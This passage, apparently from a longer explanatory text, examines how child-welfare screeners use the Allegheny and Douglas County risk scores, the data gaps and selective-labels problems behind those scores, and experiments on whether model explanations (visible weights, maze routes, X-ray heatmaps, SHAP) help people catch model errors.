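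When a teacher or relative calls the hotline, a call screener records the allegation, looks up the family in the county's databases and runs the tool. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor, the decision owner, decides. Staff must investigate any report of child abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The score matters most for the remaining reports, which concern a more general risk of harm.

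### What the score predicts

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version of the tool, which replaced the first in late 2018. This version estimates how likely a court is to order a child's removal from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The developers dropped that prediction partly because repeated calls can come from parents in a custody dispute.

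The model uses the county's records of child welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health services and births, along with the category of the current allegation, such as neglect or truancy. The developers started with 451 features and cut them to 126 with the lasso, the same penalty that shortened the list of intensive-care rules. The result is a weighted sum with an AUC of 0.760, almost the same as a random forest's 0.763. The county provides the weights on request, so an outsider could in principle read the model's criteria.

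Screeners see much less. The tool scores every child in the report and uses the highest score. For 72% of reports, the screen shows this score on a bar that runs from green at 1 to red at 20. If the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, which is the case for 24% of reports, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" message instead. The county then investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default in writing. For the other 4%, with scores below 11 and no child under 12, the tool recommends no investigation.

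The county still uses the tool, according to Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the second version was trained to predict something slightly different. A child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

### A zero can mean no history or no record

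Suppose two mothers have had treatment for depression, one at a county-funded clinic and the other with a private therapist. The county has a record of only the first mother's treatment. One of the model's features is whether a parent has no behavioural health history, and the second mother will count as having none. If recorded treatment raises the score, she will get a lower score than the first mother for the same illness.

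Moving house can have a similar effect. The model counts the months a parent has spent in Allegheny County Jail, so a father who spent last year in another county's jail gets a zero. Vaithianathan and colleagues set a feature to zero whenever the data needed to calculate it are missing. For many kinds of data, they add a second feature that marks the gap, which lets the model treat missing records differently from a clean history. The screener sees only the total score, so they can't tell from it whether a 3 comes from long, uneventful records or from hardly any records.

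Families with long public histories have the opposite problem. One feature records whether the alleged perpetrator has ever been in the county jail, and nothing that person does now can change it. HRDAG (2023), a group of data analysts who examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that the ACLU and the US Department of Justice feared the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. Such a parent might fully understand the criterion and still have no way to lower the score.

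### Outcomes only for the families investigated

The other data gap concerns outcomes. A child's removal normally follows an investigation, so the county learns what an investigation would have led to only if it carries one out. Suppose that 100 reports look identical to the model, with the same family records and the same category of allegation. In 40 of them, the caller describes something alarming, such as a toddler left alone overnight. The other 60 accounts are vague. Screeners investigate all the alarming reports and ten of the vague ones:

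| Caller's account | Reports | Investigated | Led to removal | Not investigated | Would have led to removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarming | 40 | 40 | 16 | 0 | none to count |
| Vague | 60 | 10 | 1 | 50 | unknown |
| All | 100 | 50 | 17 | 50 | unknown |

A model trained on the investigated reports learns a removal rate of 17 in 50, or 34%, and applies it to every new report of this kind. If the 50 uninvestigated reports resemble the ten vague ones that screeners did investigate, five would have led to removal, and the true rate for all 100 is 22%. If the screeners overlooked many serious cases and 20 of the 50 would have led to removal, the true rate is 37%. The county's data are consistent with both rates. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a label, meaning a known outcome. Banks face the same problem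 with the loan applicants they turn away.

The real data have a gap of about this size. Vaithianathan and colleagues had 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child in one report, but they trained and tested the model only on the 45,801 (56%) that led to an investigation. Their accuracy figures therefore describe only the kinds of family that screeners chose for investigation in those years, although the tool now scores the others too.

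Removal is also a decision by officials, and Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge the concern that their model may predict how the system responds to a family rather than the danger to the child. The county has tried to limit one form of this problem by not showing the score to investigators who visit a home, in case it biases them (Associated Press, 2017).

As an independent check, the developers linked the reports to the records of a hospital that treats most of the county's children, whether or not anyone has investigated their families. The odds of a hospital visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. The developers found no clear link overall with cancer, which abuse does not cause. They conclude that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only.

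That conclusion is too strong. Among children who were not black, the odds of a visit for cancer were 1.68 times as high for those with a high-risk report (95% interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly above the odds ratio of 1.60 for abusive injuries. Part of the link with injuries may therefore reflect something else, perhaps how often families use this hospital. For black children, the odds ratio for abusive injuries was only 1.23.

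### Screeners and the miscalculated scores

A fault in the first version of the tool created an unplanned test of whether screeners could notice wrong scores. Some database queries returned zeros for families that had a history, so the model lacked information that the county had. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with those screeners had seen between August 2016 and December 2017. Most were the same or nearly the same, but some were far off.

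Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners and supervisors chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in this range.

Staff were better at noticing a family in danger when the score was too low than at sparing a family an unnecessary investigation when it was too high. The first version of the tool labeled investigation mandatory above a certain score, although supervisors could approve an exception. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that had received it by mistake. Below the highest range of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear correction for overestimates.

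A screener who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the underestimated families, because their records and the callers' accounts were more worrying. But the staff did respond to the tool, though they didn't follow it blindly. Of the reports whose correct score called for mandatory investigation, they investigated 58% before the tool's introduction and 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

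De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test what made the corrections possible, but they suggest several explanations. Screeners had heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the history that the model had received as zeros. Many had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. Displaying its inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have led screeners to trust that summary and stop checking the records. The apartment-price experiment gives reason to worry about the second possibility.

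This is encouraging evidence about mistakes in processing records that the county holds. It is less informative about data gaps, because neither the screener nor the model can see a private therapist's notes. The screener may learn about the treatment from the caller, but only if the caller knows about it and mentions it.

### What the workers knew about the model

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine Allegheny screeners and four supervisors. After years of daily use, most knew very little about how the tool worked or which data it used, and one screener asked the interviewer about it. The county publishes long technical documents about the model, but gave its own workers little information because it feared they might enter data to get the score they wanted.

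So the workers experimented by guessing the score before running the tool and sometimes calculating it with and without a particular relative to see how much that person affected it. These were informal versions of two tests of understanding: predicting an output and finding what would change it. The workers' predictions were often accurate, but the scores still regularly surprised them.

Workers had better reasons to disagree with the score when they knew something about the family that the model did not. In one case, a high score seemed to depend largely on a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode it. In another, the score was low, but staff decided to investigate because the caller had described a visiting relative who might be dangerous. Workers also discounted repeated reports that they believed came from parents retaliating against each other. Nobody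 followed up to check whether these judgements were right.

Workers also said they felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often. Four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool, which makes it less certain that the skill De-Arteaga and colleagues observed will last.

Another approach is to show screeners the reasons for a score. *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021) describes Sibyl, a display that MIT researchers built for child-welfare screeners and tested with four kinds of explanation. The most useful was a list of the factors that raised or lowered the score in each case. Healthcare IT News reports that more than 90% of the screeners found these details useful and that seeing them generally increased trust in the predictions. The screeners disliked a comparison with past cases that had similar scores, because they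 worried it would make decisions depend less on the current report.

These results describe what screeners thought of the display, and the researchers still planned to study its effect on decisions about real cases. More trust is an improvement only if it goes to the scores that deserve it. A list of factors would also leave out the private therapist, because it can include only factors that are in the data.

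### Recorded discussions in Colorado

Interviews depend on what workers remember and choose to say. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) instead used transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The meetings took place in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a different tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide.

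The Colorado tool resembles Allegheny's. It predicts removal within two years on a scale from 1 to 20 and also uses the lasso, with 460 features. But it does not use parents' criminal records or any information from the current report, and it was trained on data from other counties around Denver, not from Douglas County. The county randomly assigned some teams to see the score, which they looked at only after reaching an initial decision.

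Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in between. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. Nobody discussed these percentages, although they would have given the 12 a definite meaning.

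Caseworkers accepted the score without question when it agreed with the team's decision, but usually looked for a fault in the tool when it didn't. They argued that the tool relied too much on a family's history, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, and lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 prompted a team to look again at cuts that might have come from abuse.

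Some of the criticism was correct. The tool could not take account of an injury described in the current report, and one team's explanation for a score of 1, the family's lack of history, was plausible. But caseworkers also attributed high scores to parents' criminal records, which the tool did not use. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know which records went into the score. Like those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, the caseworkers' explanations were plausible but partly imagined.

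Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between scores and decisions across the reports. They take this as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind, but it is weak evidence for that because it doesn't show what each team would have decided without the score. It does suggest that the caseworkers were assessing something different from what the tool predicted. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) asked five Allegheny workers about this in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, and all five agreed that the tool predicted a different kind of risk from the one they assessed. Two of them were concerned with a child's safety over the coming days or months, whereas the tool predicts two years ahead.

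*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 children's referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The Colorado caseworkers also paid attention to extreme scores, but in Northampton County those scores did change decisions.

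### What a display of data gaps could contain

The Allegheny tool already withholds a score when it has too little information, as it did for 7.5% of referrals in the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. For everyone else, it shows the same kind of number however much or little lies behind it. A fuller display might look like this, with invented figures for one family:

| Item | What the screener would see |
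| --- | --- |
| Score | 4 |
| Comparable past reports | 60, of which the county investigated 9 |
| Outcomes | 1 removal among the 9 investigated |
| Records found | Birth |
| Searched, nothing found | Child welfare, county jail, juvenile probation, county-funded behavioural health |
| Not available to the tool | Private treatment, jail records from other counties |
| Date of the data | Model trained on reports from 2010 to 2014; family's records updated yesterday |

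The low score now looks much less reassuring, because one removal in nine investigations is little evidence about the 51 families whom nobody investigated. A conformal set would not fill this gap, since its calibration cases would also come from families the county had chosen to investigate. The display can only show the screener that the evidence is limited, which might be a reason to call the child's school before deciding.

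The number of comparable reports depends on how the program measures the distance between families and what cut-off it uses. A looser cut-off could turn 60 comparable reports into 600 without adding any information about this family. The screen should therefore show which features the comparison used.

The rows for missing records would show whether the county searched its records and found nothing or had no records to search. The model may code both cases as the same zero. The display wouldn't give a screener private medical records, but she would know not to treat their absence as a sign of good health.

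The date of the training data matters because record systems change. When the second version of Allegheny's tool came into use in late 2018, the newest reports in its training data were more than four years old. In the meantime, the county had changed how it classified behavioural health diagnoses, so the developers had to drop most of those features. A screener who believed that the score still used a particular diagnosis could have been wrong.

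No published study appears to have tested a complete display of this kind with the people who make the decisions. In the closest study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami and colleagues showed sketches of possible screens to 12 Allegheny screeners and supervisors. One sketch showed a warning that a case was unusual compared with the training data and listed the features that made it so. The researchers based the warning on how many past cases lay within a certain distance of the new one. Another sketch showed the outcomes of the three most similar cases.

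In the conversations, workers were uncomfortable with comparing one family to others and with statistical ideas of uncertainty. But when the researchers asked what they would want to ask the tool, the workers were particularly interested in what made a case atypical and whether that made the score less reliable. They may want to know about gaps in the data, but not through probability curves or other families' histories.

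The study collected opinions about sketches and did not measure decisions. A stronger test could use old reports whose correct records are known. Researchers would hide some of the records, recalculate the scores and give screeners the original account of the call, with or without the display. They could then see whether the display made screeners more likely to ask for the missing information, and whether it also made them doubt scores based on complete records.

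## House-price models whose workings were shown to users

Showing people how a model works may appeal to them without helping them notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four randomised experiments, with 3,800 people in total, to measure what people do with such a display. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model whose workings only some of them could see.

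### Four ways to present the same predictions

The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York, and every participant saw the same eight facts about each one, including its size, number of bedrooms, number of bathrooms, and distance from the subway.

The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model that was a weighted sum of either all eight features or only two (bathrooms and square feet), and the screen either displayed the weights or hid them. The fifth group had no model.

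Both versions of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, except for one near the end. Differences between the four groups therefore had to come from how the screen presented the model.

Participants practised on ten apartments and learned their real prices. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers could then measure three things:

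- **Simulation:** how far the participant's guess was from the model's actual output.
- **Following the model:** how far the participant's own estimate was from the model's prediction on the first ten apartments, which had ordinary layouts.
- **Correcting the model:** the same distance on the last two apartments, for which the model's price was much too high. Here a larger distance was better.

The first unusual apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the two versions of the model priced it differently. The researchers invented the second, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued it at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom.

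### Better at predicting the model, worse at correcting it

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its outputs. But on the ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people given an eight-feature model with hidden weights followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped, because participants' own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's, though more accurate than those of people who had no model.

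On the three-bathroom apartment, every group with a model gave higher prices than the group without one. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in the planned comparison, but in a later analysis those who saw the weights were further from the real price.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were almost the same. In both experiments, when the apartments were ordinary, people who saw all eight weights were worse than the other groups at guessing the model's output, and their own estimates were further from both the model's predictions and the real prices. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

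Anyone who knew that the model added $350,000 per bathroom could predict that it would give the three-bathroom apartment a high price, but to see that the price was wrong, a participant had to notice that the apartment had only one bedroom. The two-feature model ignored bedrooms. The eight-feature model included them, but as a separate term in the sum, so it still added the full $350,000 for a third bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

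### Were people distracted by the weights?

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model. They then saw each prediction and could revise their estimate. The researchers calculated how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so they gave it a weight of 0.5. The average weight people gave the predictions did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Another group, who believed the predictions came from a human expert, responded about the same way. This time, people who saw the model's own weights were no worse at correcting the prices of the unusual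 apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons for the change. One is that the numbers in a visible model may overload people with information, so that they overlook an odd apartment. Pricing the apartments first would have made people look at the layouts before they saw any weights.

The other reason is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen. In the first two experiments, participants set their price with their guess of the model's output still on the screen. People who saw the weights had correctly guessed that the model would give a high price for the three-bathroom apartment. People whose model was hidden seem to have assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower. In the third experiment, the screen showed the participant's own first estimate instead.

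The fourth experiment had 800 participants, used only the two-feature model, and left out the guessing step. Half the participants saw a message in red whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

Without the message, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prices again, although there was no earlier guess to anchor them. The message improved estimates overall, and with it the difference between the visible and hidden models was no longer significant.

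This supports the overload account but does not settle it. Nobody tracked what participants looked at. The researchers also tested the effect of the weights separately with and without the message, which is weaker evidence than directly testing whether the message changed that effect. With the message, a small difference may remain for the 350-square-foot apartment (p = 0.10). In the third experiment, participants who saw the same weights corrected the price just as well as the others, which counts against the possibility that the weights made the high price seem justified.

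The warning was also unrealistically good, because the researchers knew what the model got wrong and wrote the warning about that. The model overpriced every apartment that carried a warning, so the experiment could not show whether people would also distrust correct predictions for unusual apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a second model could detect unusual cases, but it would produce some false alarms.

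Visible weights did help the researchers find the error. They noticed the large weight on bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments to exploit it. Similarly, the doctors who caught the asthma rule were reading the model's criteria without having to assess a patient at the same time. An organisation could therefore have experts inspect the weights before it introduces a model, then show its staff a simpler screen. The experiments did not test this arrangement, and they involved only lay people and one kind of model.

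### Feeling that one understands

A visible model may also make people feel that they understand it better than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices.

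The apartment experiments are not a clear case of this illusion. People who saw the two weights could predict the model's prices, which showed that they understood how it calculated them, but they missed a fact about the apartment.

In 2020, Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists who used the curves of additive models and also SHAP, the post hoc method that Dean and colleagues applied to their model of transplant patients. Many of the data scientists trusted these tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed, so professional training does not seem to prevent these problems.

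Some people barely look at explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted which university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the model's suggestion with or without an explanation, and then made a final choice. In one round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in an explanation, telling participants to pick the wrong answer to show they were reading. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it.

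That figure probably exaggerates how often people ignore explanations. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice already matched the model's suggestion, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people made their final choice in about half the time when the model agreed with them as when it disagreed. This saves effort, but it also means people are least likely to read an explanation when they and the model have made the same mistake.

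### What reviews of many experiments found

The apartment experiments tested one model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is in standard deviations, like the effects in the trial of conformal sets. Two of its comparisons matter here: people with AI against people alone, and people with AI against either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

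Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which an AI's help made people more accurate, but the combination did not always beat the AI alone. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%, so people would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

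The same team published a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, such as language models. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
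| Effect of explanations | Not significant | Larger gains over people alone |

In the 2024 analysis, explaining the AI's output or showing its confidence made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give both less attention. But the average covers many kinds of explanation and task, so it could hide some explanations that help and others that do harm.

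The positive 2026 result is also hard to interpret. The researchers call it exploratory because they tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments with explanations may differ from those without in other ways. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

People can also do better with an AI's help than alone without catching more of its errors. Suppose a person gets 60 of 100 cases right and the AI gets 80. If an explanation leads her to accept every one of the AI's answers, her score rises to 80, but she catches none of its 20 mistakes.

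*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that count separately how often people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Measures intended to help, which in this field include explanations, had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. This count ignores the size of each study and effect, but it gives little reason to expect that adding an explanation will usually reduce overreliance.

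### Explanations that make checking cheaper

The strongest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from experiments with mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. In many earlier experiments, explanations did not make checking much easier. For instance, reading an explanation of the answer to a comprehension question can take as much effort as reading the passage.

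Across the five experiments, 731 participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people had been on their own in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and this route went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

In small mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong suggestion, since they could easily solve the maze themselves. It made no clear difference in medium mazes either. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, the route made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions and seemed to improve their accuracy.

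The format also mattered. Another group saw the same route as a list of steps, such as "left, left, up". They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation, probably because following a long list through a maze is hard. In another version, the highlighted route turned blue after passing through a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but there were only 15 of them.

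As the theory predicts, people in the large mazes accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This is good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make, and that designers and employers can influence it.

The mazes made explanations easy to check, however, because anyone who followed a wrong route would reach the wall it crossed. The apartment model's weights did not reveal errors in this way. A participant could confirm that three bathrooms added $1,050,000, but she could not judge whether they were worth that much unless she knew the market, and then she could have priced the apartment without the model. Most decisions about loans, patients or families resemble pricing an apartment more than solving a maze.

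### How much could an explanation add?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to estimate whether an explanation could help before testing it on people. They compare the best score that a perfect reasoner could get from all the information in each case with the best score available from people's unaided answers. The difference is the most that better use of the information could add to what people already do. A randomised experiment then measures how much of that gain the explanation delivers.

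Suppose that a woman reads 100 hotel reviews, half of them fake. She calls 50 fake and 50 genuine and is right about 60. A perfect reader who used every clue in the text would be right about 85, so there are 25 points to gain. Now a program highlights suspicious phrases in 20 of the reviews, of which 15 are fake:

| | Her answers on the 20 highlighted reviews | Right before | Right if she calls all 20 fake | Total score |
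| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reader | All "genuine" | 5 | 15 | Rises from 60 to 70 |
| Second reader | All "fake" | 15 | 15 | Stays at 60 |

The second reader also starts with 60 right answers. The highlighting is equally accurate for both, but only the first reader gains information that her own answers lacked. The second could still benefit if the highlighted phrases taught her what to look for in the other 80 reviews, which would help her use information already in front of her.

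Guo and colleagues prove that a perfect reasoner never gains from an explanation. A program calculates the explanation from the features of the case and the model's prediction, so the explanation can't add any information about the truth to what those already contain. Explanations can therefore help people only because people miss things. In practice, a person may also not have seen everything that the model used. A list of factors might give a child-welfare screener new information by mentioning a jail record that she has not opened.

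The researchers applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were poor at this without help, so they had a lot of room to improve, and all three kinds of explanation raised their accuracy. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model added 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews added 8.

Highlighting random words added 7 points, and the margins of error for the three results overlap, so the content of the explanations may have contributed less than it seems. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. That would fit the idea that an explanation can help people use the information they have, but it would not mean that they had understood the model.

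In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. Most people can tell this from the text, and the explanations added almost nothing to the information already reflected in their answers. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this result, but they already knew the outcome when they did the analysis. Their estimates also depend on how a program groups similar reviews, since almost every review is unique.

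Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld, who argue that an explanation helps people make decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. The highlighted maze routes helped this way. But information can also help by changing what people pay attention to. For example, a warning that a model is unreliable might prompt a doctor to rely more on what a patient has told her. The message about unusual apartments is another example. It gave no clue to the right price, and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms were already on the screen, but people who saw it made better estimates.

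Guo and colleagues recommend that display designers first test people without explanations, then choose the explanation that adds most to what those people already get right.

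## Heatmap explanations of a biased diagnostic model

The apartment-price model had at most eight weights to display. A neural network that reads chest X-rays can have millions, so developers often show a heatmap instead. This post hoc explanation is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the image that most affected the output. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice when a model is wrong.

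### A trial with 457 clinicians

The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 American states. Each assessed nine patients online, all with acute respiratory failure, meaning their lungs could not supply the body with enough oxygen. For each patient, the participants read the symptoms and test results, looked at a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be the cause. According to The Hospitalist, two cases came without a model's estimates, to measure baseline accuracy. Six came with a model's estimate for each disease, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

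In three of the six cases, the estimates came from a reasonably accurate model. In the other three, they came from a model with a deliberate bias. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes three versions of the bias, of which each participant met one:

| Disease | When the biased model always rated the disease as highly likely |
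| --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
| COPD | The X-ray had gone through an image filter |

About half the participants (226) saw a heatmap alongside the model's estimates. Jabbour and colleagues intended the biased model's heatmaps to look obviously wrong. They had trained the "pneumonia" model to predict age instead, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, and left the lungs unmarked.

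Without a model, the participants were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on a radiology news site, gives their accuracy with each model:

| | Estimates only | Estimates with heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy with that model was 2.3 points higher when clinicians also saw heatmaps (the table's figures are rounded), but Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Heatmaps also came with a 1.5-point gain when the model was sound, so there is little sign that they helped clinicians tell the two models apart. If clinicians had taken the highlighted bones as a warning, the gain with the biased model should have been much larger. Most of the lost accuracy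 came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have.

Of the participants, 66.7% did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased for certain groups of patients. A clinician unaware of this has little reason to be suspicious when a heatmap highlights a collarbone. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that clinicians may need more training with heatmaps, and that a description in words might work better than an image.

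An online survey differs from work on a ward, and the participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34. Each saw only three cases with biased estimates, whereas a doctor who used such a model for months might notice that it diagnosed pneumonia in everyone over 80. But few real models have a bias this crude, and a subtler one would be harder to spot in a heatmap.

Other research supports the narrower finding that a heatmap adds little to a prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of explanations in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and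 colleagues. The same review describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trust, but these ratings do not show whether the heatmaps improved diagnosis.

### How programs calculate an explanation

The simplest heatmaps use gradients, which measure how much the model's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia score by 0.002, the pixel's gradient is 0.2. The heatmap colours the pixels with the largest gradients most strongly. Grad-CAM, another common method, measures how sensitive the score is to the features in one of the network's last layers, so it marks broad regions instead of single pixels.

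LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour around a single case. It works with tables of data as well as images, and only needs to run the model repeatedly, without access to its inner workings.

Gradients and LIME both measure how a model's output changes when a case changes a little. Suppose a bank's model gives one point for each $1,000 of savings, up to 20 points. An applicant with $30,000 in savings gets all 20 points, but both methods will give savings no weight, because slightly more or less money would not change her score.

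SHAP avoids this by comparing the case with a baseline, usually the average output over the training data. It divides the difference among the features with Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. Here is a model with two features, fever and an age over 80, with invented figures:

| Information about the patient | Predicted risk of pneumonia |
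| --- | --- |
| Neither feature | 10% |
| Fever only | 30% |
| Age only | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

The effect of each feature depends on which one the program adds first. If it starts with fever, fever adds 20 points and age then adds 30. If it starts with age, age adds 10 points and fever then adds 40. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

- fever = (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points
- age = (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points

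The two values add up to 50 percentage points, exactly the difference between the 60% prediction and the 10% baseline. This property is called completeness.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. An exact calculation would also cover every combination of features. The pneumonia data with the asthma pattern had 46 features, which make about 70 trillion combinations, so the program uses a random sample of them. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) that two runs of SHAP on the same prediction can therefore produce different lists of important features.

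### What a highlighted region leaves open

A heatmap shows which part of an image affected the output, but not what the model inferred from that part. If a lung is highlighted, the model may have responded to the white patches typical of pneumonia or to an image filter that had changed the contrast there. Many heatmaps also show only the size of an effect, not its direction, so the highlighted region might have lowered the pneumonia score.

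Clinicians also have to interpret highlighted regions that look irrelevant. To see what was wrong with the biased pneumonia model, a clinician had to realise that the highlighted bones might reveal the patient's age, then consider whether the model was relying on age too heavily. It is hard to tell from one image, because older people get pneumonia more often. A heatmap over the bones could not show that the model rated pneumonia as highly likely in every patient over 80.

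### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

Researchers can test whether an explanation depends on the model at all before asking whether people understand it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took networks trained to recognise photos, clothes and handwritten digits and replaced their learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heatmap should change substantially.

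Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed, as did a method that combines it with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Such outlines look convincing because they follow the shape of the object that a person would also consider important.

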